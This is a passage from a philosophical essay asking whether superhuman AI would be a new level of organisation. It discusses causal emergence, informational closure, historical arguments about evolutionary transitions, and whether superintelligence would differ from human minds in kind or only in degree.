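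The measure can also be highest for odd groupings. In another of Hoel's examples, seven states have different effects, but effective information is still highest when they form a single group. The effect of being in that group then depends on which of the seven states the system is in. Total cholesterol is a real variable with this problem, because it combines kinds of cholesterol that have different effects on the heart. Zhang and colleagues also note that the best grouping may not be unique and may not match how the detailed system changes over time.

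In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) revises the theory to address some of these criticisms. He first discards any grouping whose behaviour is inconsistent with the detailed system's. He then scores each remaining description on two properties. Determinism is high when each state reliably leads to one next state, and specificity is high when different states lead to different next states. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is their sum minus 1. The original theory's effective information equals this score multiplied by log₂ of the number of states, so the revision in effect removes the system's size from the calculation.

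In the revised theory, several scales can also contribute at once, whereas the earlier version picked out only the best. In the four-state system, the detailed description scores 0.41. Merging two of the wandering states raises the score to 0.58, and adding the third raises it to 1, for gains of 0.17 and 0.42. Hoel calls a system more complex when its gains are spread over many scales rather than coming mostly from one. A brain, with its neurons, columns of neurons and whole regions, would probably be complex in this sense.

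Hoel says that the new gains do not depend on the uniform weights that critics objected to. This holds for the four-state system, where matching weights still give a rise from 0.41 to 0.81. Both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, but the grouped one scores higher because its maximum is one bit instead of two. So the revised measure reflects how efficiently a description uses its distinctions. That is useful to know about a proposed level, and an orthodox reductionist can accept it.

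Treating a gain as necessary for a level raises a further problem. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) presents thermodynamics as a typical case of causal emergence, because molecules collide at random while the laws of temperature and pressure are reliable. But if we describe the collisions by the exact laws of classical mechanics, each state leads to exactly one next state, and no two states lead to the same one. The detailed description then gets a perfect score, and no grouping of states can improve on it. Hoel accepts that gains vanish in such systems, but replies that few causal models in science are like this.

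Hoel's test might miss a new level in some AI systems. One example is a program that writes one word at a time, never uses chance and keeps everything it has written. Two different texts can never become the same text when a word is added to each, so the detailed description gets the maximum score. The test would therefore find no causal emergence in this program, even if its behaviour followed very simple laws. An investigator could leave part of the text out of the program's state, but then the result would depend on what she left out.

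### Closure

When a program runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, and the behaviour of individual electrons in the chip makes no difference as long as the chip works. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use this independence as a model for emergence in general. They call a level closed when it already contains all the information that matters for its future.

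Let X be the detailed history of a system and Z the coarse-grained history that we get from it. The level described by Z is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing provides about another. In other words, the level's own past predicts its future as well as the full detail would. The grouping of states 1, 2 and 3 in the four-state system passes. Once we know that the system is in A, knowing which of the three states it is in does not help us predict whether it will stay in A. The bad grouping fails, because state 4 always stays in its group while state 3 leaves with a probability of two thirds. Someone who knew only that the system had started in that group would predict the first step less well than someone who knew the exact state.

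Rosas and colleagues define causal closure separately, by comparing two models. One is the simplest model that predicts the level's future from its own past, and the other is the simplest model that predicts the same future from the detailed past. The level is causally closed if the two models have matching states. They prove that this requirement is equivalent to equal predictive power, although it sounds stronger. They also prove that we can obtain a simpler theory of such a level by coarse-graining the detailed theory, so we would not have to start from nothing.

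Prediction alone does not establish causation. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving its needle would not cause one. Rosas and colleagues warn that closure establishes what would happen under intervention only if the data cover the whole system, and otherwise gives only a best guess. For an AI system, recording the numbers inside it would not be enough, because its behaviour also depends on people and other systems that nobody can record completely.

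Closure is also too easy to achieve. If we put all the states of a system into one group, the group's future is perfectly predictable because the system never leaves it. Pure noise is also closed, since neither its own past nor any further detail helps to predict it. A system that contains two copies of the same process seems to have two levels but has only one. Rosas and colleagues deal with these cases by comparing the simplest model of each candidate level. The model for a single group or for noise has only one state, which marks the level as trivial. Two copies of a process have the same model, so they count as one level.

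Hoel objects that closure identifies the valid descriptions of a system without showing that any of them contributes anything. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, also think that consistency is not enough. They require a permitted grouping that does more than rename the states and that improves some property chosen beforehand. A coarser description does not always bring such an improvement. Reducing a network of 450 nodes to nine communities made it more cohesive on all three of their measures in one example, but less cohesive on all three in another.

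Liu and Zhang add that measures of emergence can rank the same system differently. They conclude that emergence depends on the observer, in the sense that it is always relative to a grouping and a property. As with the glider in the Game of Life, this need not make levels a matter of opinion, because the system determines whether the grouping an investigator chooses to test is closed.

### Does nature have levels at all?

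Some philosophers think that talk of levels does more harm than good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* notes that no general definition of levels has won wide acceptance, and that several authors now offer accounts that apply only in particular contexts. A single set of levels for all of nature has trouble with ordinary cases. For example, Oppenheim and Putnam's list implies that a living thing decomposes completely into cells, but the salts dissolved in an animal's blood are part of the animal without being part of any cell.

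Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, propose replacing universal levels with scale. An ecologist can study a forest over metres or kilometres, and over days or centuries, without deciding which level it belongs to. They allow "quasi levels" where investigation at different scales supports them. Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, argues that we can use scale (how big or fast things are) and composition (what they are made of) to explain everything we wanted levels to explain. He mainly criticises the idea of levels of mechanisms, which places a part one level below the mechanism it helps to work, as a valve is below the heart. He considers this the most plausible account available, but fundamentally flawed.

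One might defend the concept of levels by making it more precise, or by treating it as a rough guide with exceptions. Potochnik (2021), in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, finds drawbacks in both strategies and thinks that pursuing them side by side makes matters worse. The word "above" illustrates the danger, because it is easy to slide from one meaning, "made of", to another, "more capable than". *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* (2022) explores dropping the word "level" except in narrow uses, such as the levels of a building.

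The philosopher Craver, who developed the account that Eronen attacks, replies that levels of mechanisms are central to how the special sciences explain things. He also thinks it is impractical to dictate which metaphors scientists use. His levels are local. A heart valve is below the heart because of what it contributes to pumping, and one can say this without deciding whether the valve is on the same level as a nerve cell in the foot.

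The sceptics have a good case against a single hierarchy of levels for the whole of nature. If they are right, we should not expect superhuman AI to be the next level in it. But none of the tests relies on such a hierarchy. The grouping of states 1, 2 and 3 is closed whether or not we call the result a level, and Eronen could describe it in terms of scale and composition. The tests can still support a smaller claim about one system at a time, that it has a self-contained description in terms other than those of psychology.

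### What to measure in an AI system

The detailed description of an AI system should consist of its inputs and the numbers inside its network as it runs. If we started from the electrons in the chips instead, the program would count as a new level, as it does in any computer.

| Test | What one would measure | What would count as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Effective theory (Krakauer and colleagues) | How well a few broad variables predict the system's behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, with and without the numbers inside the network | Good forecasts from a far shorter description, which the internal numbers barely improve |
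| Causal emergence (Hoel) | What the system does next after an experimenter puts it into many different internal states, scored for the detailed states and for groups of them | A consistent grouping that scores higher than the detailed states, including when the two descriptions use matching weights |
| Closure (Rosas and colleagues) | How well the system's broad past predicts its broad future, compared with its complete detailed past | Equally good predictions of a future that is neither constant nor random, and the same broad results however an experimenter produces the broad state |

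An investigator can't expect exact equality outside small models, so she would have to decide beforehand how large a shortfall to tolerate. She should also choose the groupings using one set of records and test them on another. With billions of numbers to group, she could otherwise find a pattern that exists only in the first set.

Any test that compares forecasts has a more serious problem. To show that the internal numbers add nothing to the forecast, someone has to try to use them. If the system is too complicated for our best methods, the detailed forecast will be poor because of our limitations, and the level will look closed when it isn't. This would repeat Broad's mistake about silver chloride. Interventions give some protection, because if experimenters produce the same broad state in many different ways and the system then behaves differently, some of the detail matters, even if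 nobody can say how.

A computer could search for groupings, and it might find one that passes every test but that no person can put into words. People would then have good evidence that a level existed without understanding what its variables were, so they could confirm in outline both that there was a new level and that humans did not understand it.

Passing the test would not show that the level is new, because the successful variables might be ordinary beliefs and goals. To rule this out, we need to compare the new description with a psychological description of the same system. In Rosas and colleagues' framework, the two could be related in more than one way. For example, two independent programs running on one machine can each form a closed level, with neither above the other. If the new variables were groupings of psychological states, and knowing those states in detail did not improve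 forecasts of the new variables, the new level would be above the psychological, as a market price is above the wishes of individual buyers. If the new variables were not groupings of psychological states, and they predicted behaviour that beliefs and goals did not, the new level would be alongside the psychological.

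## Does the sequence from matter to mind give reason to expect another level?

All of these tests need a system to examine, and nobody has a greatly superhuman one. Some writers think we can still say something in advance about whether it would be a new level by looking at how the known levels arose.

1. New levels have appeared repeatedly: matter, then life, then mind.
2. Nothing marks mind as the last of them.
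3. We should therefore expect another.
4. Artificial intelligence is the likeliest candidate.

The Principia Cybernetica project, a group of systems theorists who published online in the 1990s, was unusually open about reasoning from the past in this way. In *Metasystem Transition Theory*, they reconstruct evolution since the Big Bang as a single sequence and claim that extrapolating it gives "a first glimpse of what the future might bring".

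### Alexander's case that mind is not the last level

The philosopher Samuel Alexander gave the classic version in *Space, Time and Deity* (1920). He thought the world began as bare space and time, from which matter, life and mind arose in turn. Each was a new quality that appeared in some of the things that already had the previous one. In a living body, for example, only certain brain processes are complex enough to have the quality of mind, and the rest of the body keeps them going.

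In *Deity and God*, a chapter that the Gifford Archives reproduce, Alexander uses "deity" for the next quality to emerge, so what the word refers to depends on where one stands, rather like "tomorrow". For us it is whatever comes after mind, but for creatures that were alive and had no minds, it was mind itself. If beings with deity ever exist, there will be a further quality ahead of them too.

Alexander held that we can't know what deity is like, but he thought it would differ from mind in kind and not be "a mere enlargement of mind". A being with deity would also have a mind, just as we have a metabolism, and it could study minds from above, as we study living things. But the mind beneath deity need not be human. He wrote that assuming otherwise would be like a race of seaweeds holding that mind, when it came, must be founded on the life of seaweeds.

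By this standard, superintelligence as usually defined would not be a new level, because it would only have more of a quality that already exists. Alexander did not think nations qualified either. People in a crowd or a state change one another's thoughts and feelings, but he saw no reason to believe the group has a mind of its own.

He expected deity partly because he saw nothing in mind that requires us to stop there, and partly because he thought time is infinite and is the source of growth. He believed that the universe has a "nisus", or striving, towards higher qualities, and in the Gifford Archives' *Deity and the Religious Sentiment* he added that religious feeling verifies this. Few readers now share that metaphysics. Without it, the only reason left to expect another level is that nobody knows why the series would stop, but it could stop for a reason we don't know.

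The past record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Alexander lists only two steps after matter, to life and to mind. Anyone who counts these steps must have a mind, so they must live somewhere where both steps have happened. We would therefore find that both had happened on Earth even if this sequence were extraordinarily rare. The Moon, for example, is nearly as old as the Earth but seems never to have developed life.

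### Turchin's metasystem transitions

The argument would be stronger if we knew what produces new levels. The Soviet computer scientist Valentin Turchin (1977), in *The Phenomenon of Science*, proposed a mechanism. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition* sets it out step by step. Take a system S, such as a single cell, and make copies of it, perhaps with variations. Then unite the copies in a larger system S′, which also contains a mechanism that controls them. The creation of S′ is a metasystem transition. If A is the highest activity of the old system, the new system has a new activity, A′:

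control of A = A′

The web page then applies the formula repeatedly, from the first animals that could move to human society:

- control of position = movement
- control of movement = simple reflex
- control of simple reflexes = complex reflex
- control of reflexes = associating
- control of associating = human thinking
- control of human thinking = culture

For instance, an animal that pulls away when touched controls its movements, and one that learns to associate a sound with food has some control over its reflexes.

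Turchin also held, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* explains, that once a controller exists, more parts and more varied ones become useful. This variety makes a better controller more useful in turn, so the parts and the controller drive each other's growth until the system reaches a new balance. For example, after single cells began to cooperate, organisms formed from more and more of them, up to the size of present-day animals.

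This definition improves on a cosmic striving because it specifies what sort of event makes a level and what we should see afterwards. But it covers too much. The same web page counts both the formation of an army from conscripts and the programming language Fortran as metasystem transitions. The highest activity of a mechanical calculator is arithmetic. In a computer, a stored program controls the arithmetic, and with Fortran a translator produces that program from what the user writes, which makes three levels of control. If Fortran counts, there will certainly be more metasystem transitions, but this is no reason to expect anything comparable to the origin of life. Counting only the great transitions would require some other way to pick them out, and would leave us with only a handful of cases again. Loren Graham, who wrote the foreword to Turchin's book, predicted that critics would ask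 whether the term was clear enough.

Under the formula, the next level would be "control of culture", so an AI system would have to direct what whole societies think and do to qualify. According to the web page, when a computer is an instrument, the human user is always at the top of the hierarchy. A superhuman system that only did as people told it would therefore rank below its users, however able it was. Turchin expected machines to take over uncreative work and people to move on to whatever was still creative. He thought it highly probable that human beings were the crown of evolution in the cosmos, with science as the highest level.

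### Who chose the steps?

There are several different lists of the transitions in Turchin's theory. Graham's foreword gives the origin of life, self-consciousness, language and scientific method as examples. Elsewhere Turchin names self-copying molecules, multicellular organisms, intelligent organisms and human society. *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (2015) finds three transitions within human history alone. None of these lists matches the sequence of matter, life and mind. An author who can choose transitions this freely can make the series as long as he likes and make it seem to speed up.

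In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil presents a version of the sequence in which acceleration is central. He divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. In his account, each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before to create the next, as DNA guided the development of brains. The fifth and sixth epochs were forecasts, so he had four observed cases.

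In each of Kurzweil's first four epochs, information is stored in something new, first in the structure of atoms, then in DNA, then in patterns of neural activity, and then in the designs of hardware and software. The fifth combines two of these, so by the standard that separates the earlier epochs, it is not clearly a step of the same kind, even though Kurzweil expects its effects to be immense. He quotes the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who compared the coming change to the difference between humans and the lower animals.

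Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of important events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It shows how long ago each event happened and how long passed before the next, on scales where each division is ten times the last. The points fall close to a straight line. About two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, and 14 years between the personal computer and the web.

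However, a line like this appears whenever people list recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose someone picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million years ago and so on. The gaps between them are 900 million years, 90 million years and 9 million years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's chart whatever the events were. A Roman historian who chose events this way would have found that history was accelerating towards Roman times.

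Kurzweil acknowledges that the chart reflects his own view of what mattered, but he also combines 15 lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and gets much the same line. He also cites the physicist Theodore Modis, who grouped events from such lists into 28 milestones. This is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't correct for a bias that all the compilers share because they lived at the recent end of the series. Technology surely has changed faster in the last two centuries than in the Stone Age, but we can't tell from the chart how much of its line comes from history and how much from the way people remember it.

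### Chaisson's energy rate density

Measuring something is one way to avoid arguments about lists. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* treats evolution as having a trajectory when some characteristic, such as size, complexity or the scale of cooperation, keeps changing in one direction. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) proposes energy rate density, which applies to stars as well as organisms. It is the energy that passes through a system per second per unit of mass. Chaisson reports it in ergs per second per gram, and dividing by 10,000 gives watts per kilogram.

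| System | Energy rate density (watts per kilogram) |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Recently evolved plants | about 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Mouse brain | 10 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop | 28 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s | 32 |
| Humanity as a whole, with the energy it uses | 50 |
| F-15 fighter jet | 6,100 |

The Sun comes last because its enormous output is spread over an enormous mass. Chaisson finds that the values rise from physical to biological to cultural systems, and that this rise has accelerated over about 14 billion years. He takes the values as a measure of complexity but warns that they do not measure intelligence.

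The warning is necessary, because on these figures a mouse's brain has two-thirds of the score of a human brain, and a laptop scores slightly less than a 1970s supercomputer of roughly the same speed. Making a chip do the same work with half the power would halve its score. In a comment on the paper, Modis called the measure the best attempt he had seen to quantify complexity, but complained that nobody will accept that cycling is ten times as complex as playing the violin. Chaisson's own figures make it four times. Modis also objected to the high score of jet engines, and it is hard to believe that a fighter jet is 3,000 times as complex as its pilot. Chaisson answers that flying machines are extraordinarily complex. That may be true, but the scores seem to reflect power at least as much as complexity.

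Chaisson thinks something will replace humanity as the most complex system known, but he considers this transition "neither more nor less significant" than many earlier ones, such as the formation of stars and galaxies, the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms and the birth of language. His view is a useful corrective to writers who treat the present as the turning point of cosmic history. But it partly reflects his decision to compare events only by the energy that flows through the resulting systems, which would miss anything else that makes one of them unusual.

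His figures also give little support to the idea of a new level. He concludes that the basic differences between complex systems are of degree, not of kind, whereas a new level would need regularities stated in its own terms. A rise from 15 to 28 watts per kilogram does not show whether such regularities exist. He also does not claim that the rise must continue at its present rate, since the values for particular types of system often grow quickly and then level off.

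### From "another level" to "this technology"

Even if another level is coming, it doesn't follow that superhuman AI is that level, and none of these writers quite says that it is. Alexander thought it pointless to guess what form the next beings would take. Principia Cybernetica Web expects the next transition to integrate people, and leaves open whether the result would be many "meta-beings" or a single "super-being". Kurzweil expects human beings to merge with their machines, in a world that is "still human". Chaisson thinks that people and machines might merge or coexist, or that one might come to dominate the other.

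The next level may already exist, because societies are made up of people, and Turchin's list puts culture directly after thinking. If so, the sequence up to mind did give good reason to expect another level, and that level appeared thousands of years ago. Anyone applying the argument to AI would then have to argue for a level above society, or for a second one alongside it.

The best reason to favour AI as the candidate for the next level is speed. Kurzweil estimates that the most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, while the capacity of computers was roughly doubling every year. If a new level appears in the next few centuries, natural selection will almost certainly have been too slow to produce it, so it will have come from technology, changes in how people organise themselves, or both. But this argument assumes that a new level will appear that soon.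 The step from life to mind took billions of years, and without the acceleration Kurzweil describes, the sequence gives no reason to expect the next step soon.

The argument from history shows that mind need not be the highest level just because it is the highest we know. Life arose from non-living matter, and minds from things without minds, so the idea of a further step is not absurd. But we can't infer from this history how likely that step is, when it would happen or what would take it. The case that AI would be a new level has to rest on what the systems themselves would be like. On Alexander's account, they would have to differ in kind from human minds, while on Turchin's, something would have to bring many minds under common control. Biologists have developed Turchin's idea more strictly in their work on evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which separate organisms become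 parts of a larger one.

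## Would a greatly superhuman mind differ from ours in kind or in degree?

Alexander thought that an enlarged mind would still be a mind, and that only something different in kind would count as the next level. Two minds differ in degree if the same terms explain both and only the quantities change, as when one person can keep five digits in her head and another can keep nine. They differ in kind if explaining one requires terms that are useless for explaining the other. A dog differs in kind from an oak tree, for example, because it can remember where it buried a bone and the tree has no memory.

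### Chimpanzees, people and machines

A popular argument for a difference in kind compares humans with other apes. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name, attributes human dominance to capabilities that other animals' brains lack, and observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is made of much the same sorts of cells, but no chimpanzee would work out why the tides rise, however long it lived. If a fairly small change in a brain can make this much difference, a machine that differs from us much more might have abilities that we lack completely, just as chimpanzees completely lack the ability to do astronomy.

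*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

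A single mind would seem to differ from ours in kind only if it were superior in quality, not just faster. To someone thinking a million times faster than we do, a one-second pause in conversation would feel like eleven and a half days. They would find this strange and probably be very bored, but boredom is a psychological state, so the difference still looks like one of degree. In an early email, Bostrom (1998) called a sped-up human brain "weak" superintelligence and kept "strong" for an intellect that is also qualitatively superior. He gave the example of a dog's brain, which would not match a human intellect however much we sped it up.

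*Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, from an online discussion of the book, objects that people, unlike dogs, can carry out any computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and it can compute anything that any known computer can. A patient person with enough paper can follow the same rules, so a quality superintelligence might only be doing quickly what we could do slowly. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues from physics for the same limit, that no machine, however intelligent, will compute what a Turing machine cannot. He argues that at most it could solve problems with fewer computing resources, as quantum computers do when factoring large numbers.

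But a difference in speed can be enormous. If a computer performs a million billion steps a second, a person who performs one step a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work. She also need not understand any of it, since she would only be following rules about symbols. And if Fox is right, cells, thunderstorms and stock markets do not compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, so anyone who used this limit to rule out a new level would have to rule out biology and economics as well.

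A better objection is that much of the gap between chimpanzees and people may not lie in individual minds. Most of us could not explain the tides either if nobody had told us how. Bostrom takes the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands as evidence that we owe our achievements largely to better brains and not to membership of a giant collective. But even an isolated band inherits its language, tools and knowledge of which roots are poisonous from thousands of earlier people.

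Attempts to share that inheritance with chimpanzees are more informative. In the 1970s a chimpanzee called Nim grew up among people who taught him sign language. He learned about 125 signs but rarely combined them into anything like a sentence. So the brain does matter, though perhaps largely because it lets individuals draw on what the group knows.

Even if brain differences explained the whole gap between chimpanzees and people, that gap would not amount to a new level of organisation. Psychologists study both species and use many of the same terms for them, including memory, attention, goals and learning from reward. They need some extra terms for people, such as grammar and promising, but not a different science. The sciences that apply only to people, such as economics, mostly describe what happens between them. If a superintelligence stood to us as we stand to chimpanzees, psychologists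 might similarly need more terms to describe a single system, while any entirely new science would concern groups.

The word "quality" is also ambiguous. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticises Bostrom for moving between several notions of intelligence, including the whole range of human cognitive abilities, a single quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. If intelligence is a single quantity, a quality superintelligence has more of it than we do. If intelligence is a collection of abilities, the system might have one that we lack, comparable to our ability to make sense of a visual scene. Convincing examples are hard to think of, but a chimpanzee would presumably have the same trouble thinking of grammar.

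### A mind that engineers can copy, pause and merge

A digital mind might also differ from ours in kind because of how it is organised, whatever its abilities. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. Two of them, exact copying and pooled learning, are each hard to reconcile with some part of psychology.

| Digital advantage | What it strains in psychology | Nearest human case |
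|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output (several books in seconds) | Attention as a narrow channel | Skimming a page |
| Faster internal processing | The normal pace of thought | Quick and slow thinkers |
| Larger working memory and better memorisation | Limits on recall, and forgetting | People with exceptional memories |
| Moving from one computer to another, perhaps while running | One mind in one body | None |
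| Exact copying, including memories, with halting and restoring | The self, development and death | Identical twins, or general anaesthesia |
| Sharing what separate copies have learned | Memory as a record of one's own past | Hearing about other people's experiences |

Differences in speed and memory are clearly differences of degree, since people already vary in both. Copying is harder to classify. Suppose an AI system agrees at eleven o'clock to keep a secret, and engineers make an exact copy of it at noon. Both systems now remember agreeing. If the copy gives the secret away, did it break its word, or did it never give its word? If the engineers then restore the copy from a backup made at ten o'clock, it will remember neither the secret nor the agreement.

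We can usually assume that a person who remembers making a promise is the one who made it, and that people go through the stages of life in order. But a digital system could begin with many lifetimes of simulated experience, or return to the state it was in before it learned something. Genewein and colleagues mention a scenario in which a system would lose almost nothing by dying, because a perfect backup is available.

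Psychologists have dealt with unusual minds before, and improved their theories by doing so. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events. Yet he got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising. Psychologists concluded that there is more than one kind of memory.

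Merged AI systems may be a similar case. Engineers can work out how different experiences would change the numerical settings of many copies, average those changes, and apply the average to every copy. Each copy may then have skills that come partly from experiences it never had, a little like Molaison's skill at tracing. Whatever a copy's history, its beliefs and goals still help us predict what it will do. If it has just learned that a bridge is closed, we can expect it to plan a route that avoids the bridge.

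These features also don't depend on superhuman ability. Engineers can already copy, halt and restore an ordinary chatbot. If that is enough to put a system beyond psychology, then systems that differ from us in kind have existed for years.

The argument is most persuasive when many copies act at once, but then it depends on how we count them. A million copies that share what they learn might be a million minds, in which case any new regularities belong to a group. Or they might be one mind with a million bodies, which human psychology does little to prepare us for. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence avoids drawing a precise line between individuals and collectives, but anyone making a claim about levels has to draw one.

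### One scale for every agent

The mathematical case for a difference in degree rests on the Legg–Hutter score. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
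- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
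- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Improving by 0.1 in the simpler environment therefore adds about a hundred times as much to an agent's overall score as going from zero to a perfect result in the other. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as people do when they continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10.

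They then compare real and imaginary agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. So does IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because it can only play chess. Even a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher. An agent with a longer memory does better than the crude learner, and one that also looks two steps ahead does better still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score.

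This scale has no natural break between human and superhuman. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) counts the scale's continuity as an advantage over the Turing test, which a machine can only pass or fail. But a continuous score can hide differences that we would ordinarily call differences in kind. One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting for the same two turns. An agent that only considers its next reward will rest, except when it acts at random. A psychologist would say that only the agent that chooses to climb can plan, but on the Legg–Hutter scale the two agents differ only in their scores.

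The formula also doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent, so two systems that work in completely different ways could get the same score. Genewein and colleagues accept that agents with similar scores may have very different abilities. They also expect real systems to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

Even the order of agents on the scale is uncertain. The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language. Legg and Hutter expected this to make little difference to complexity if the choice was reasonable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice can make an enormous difference to intelligence scores. With a suitable machine, any computable way of behaving can score as close to the maximum as we like, while an AIXI built for a different machine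 can score close to the minimum. For example, someone could choose a language in which by far the shortest program describes a world that rewards agents for doing nothing. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective". (Hutter is an author of both papers.)

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and the problems people want a superintelligence to solve probably take longer than that to describe. Nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system, and Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether humans would do much better than some machine-learning programs. The measure shows how intelligence could be one quantity, but it gives little reason to think that minds differ only in that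 quantity.

### Predicting a mind better than one's own

Someone who plays against a strong chess computer cannot reliably predict its next move, or she would be as strong as it is. But she can predict that it will take a queen she leaves undefended, and that she will lose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett often used chess computers to explain what he called the intentional stance (*The Intentional Stance*, 1987). To take this stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of.

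The intentional stance, which predicts an agent's behaviour from its beliefs and desires, provides a good argument for continuity between human and superhuman minds. A more capable agent misses fewer opportunities to get what it wants, so the stance should work at least as well for a superintelligence as it does for us, provided we know what it wants and try to predict what it will achieve rather than how.

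The usual objection to Dennett's intentional stance is that it applies too easily. For example, we can say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Dennett accepted this, but we can predict the thermostat equally well from a description of its switch. A superhuman system could likewise fit a description in terms of beliefs and goals but fit another description better.

Knowing that a system pursues its goals efficiently doesn't let us predict what it will do unless we also know what those goals are, and it might have goals for which we have no words. Dennett's account would still apply, because the system would still have beliefs and goals, but the most useful generalisations might concern what those beliefs and goals were about. Similarly, economists assume that buyers want things, but their laws are about prices.

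Moreover, much of psychology is about how people fall short of ideal rationality. We forget things, get tired, fall for illusions and can attend to only a few objects at once. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, argued that the behaviour of a well-adapted system mostly reflects the task it faces, and that we learn about its inner workings when it reaches its limits, as we learn about a bridge's materials when the load is too heavy.

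A superhuman system would probably have different limits from ours, so its mistakes might be the best place to look for regularities that psychology does not cover. Language models that could write a competent essay used to miscount the letters in a short word, partly because they receive text in chunks that often contain several letters. This error is easy to understand once we know about the chunks, but we would not have predicted it from theories of human attention or memory.

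### Does human writing set a ceiling?

We might expect language models to think in human concepts because they are trained on human writing. Genewein and colleagues discuss a stronger hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner, which they call the abstraction barrier. Under this hypothesis, systems trained mainly on human work may be unable to form basic concepts that people have not already formed.

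They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with its science limited to what people knew before Isaac Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If the hypothesis is right, a single system might stay at about human level except in speed and memory, although large groups of systems could still go much further. In Bostrom's terms, we could have speed and collective superintelligence without quality superintelligence.

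This thought experiment is rather unfair, since nobody who knew only the science before Newton arrived at general relativity either. A fairer test is whether a model could take the next step. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether an AI system could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. In 2025 he thought the answer was clearly no.

Lerchner expects a barrier on the grounds that computation cannot discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. This claim is highly disputed if "experiencing" means conscious. If it means being in contact with the world, engineers could give a system sensors and a laboratory, and the barrier would apply to only one way of training machines. Genewein and colleagues agree that learning through interaction might overcome it, though experiments would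 slow the system down because it would have to wait for chemical reactions to finish.

Human examples do not limit how well AI can play board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, but it could learn from a perfect simulation because the rules of a game provide one. We have no such simulation of the physical world. Mathematics is an intermediate case. Genewein and colleagues mention several recent results by AI systems, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But people had posed the problem in human terms, so we cannot tell from the proof's existence whether the system needed a new concept to find it.

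Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist whose argument the same report discusses, gives a reason to expect digital minds to have concepts unlike ours. People can process far more information than they can communicate, so they have to compress what they know into broad abstractions. Machines can exchange information much faster, and Lawrence suggests they may not form such abstractions, or may form much finer ones. If so, the kinds of beliefs and goals we put into sentences might describe a digital mind badly.

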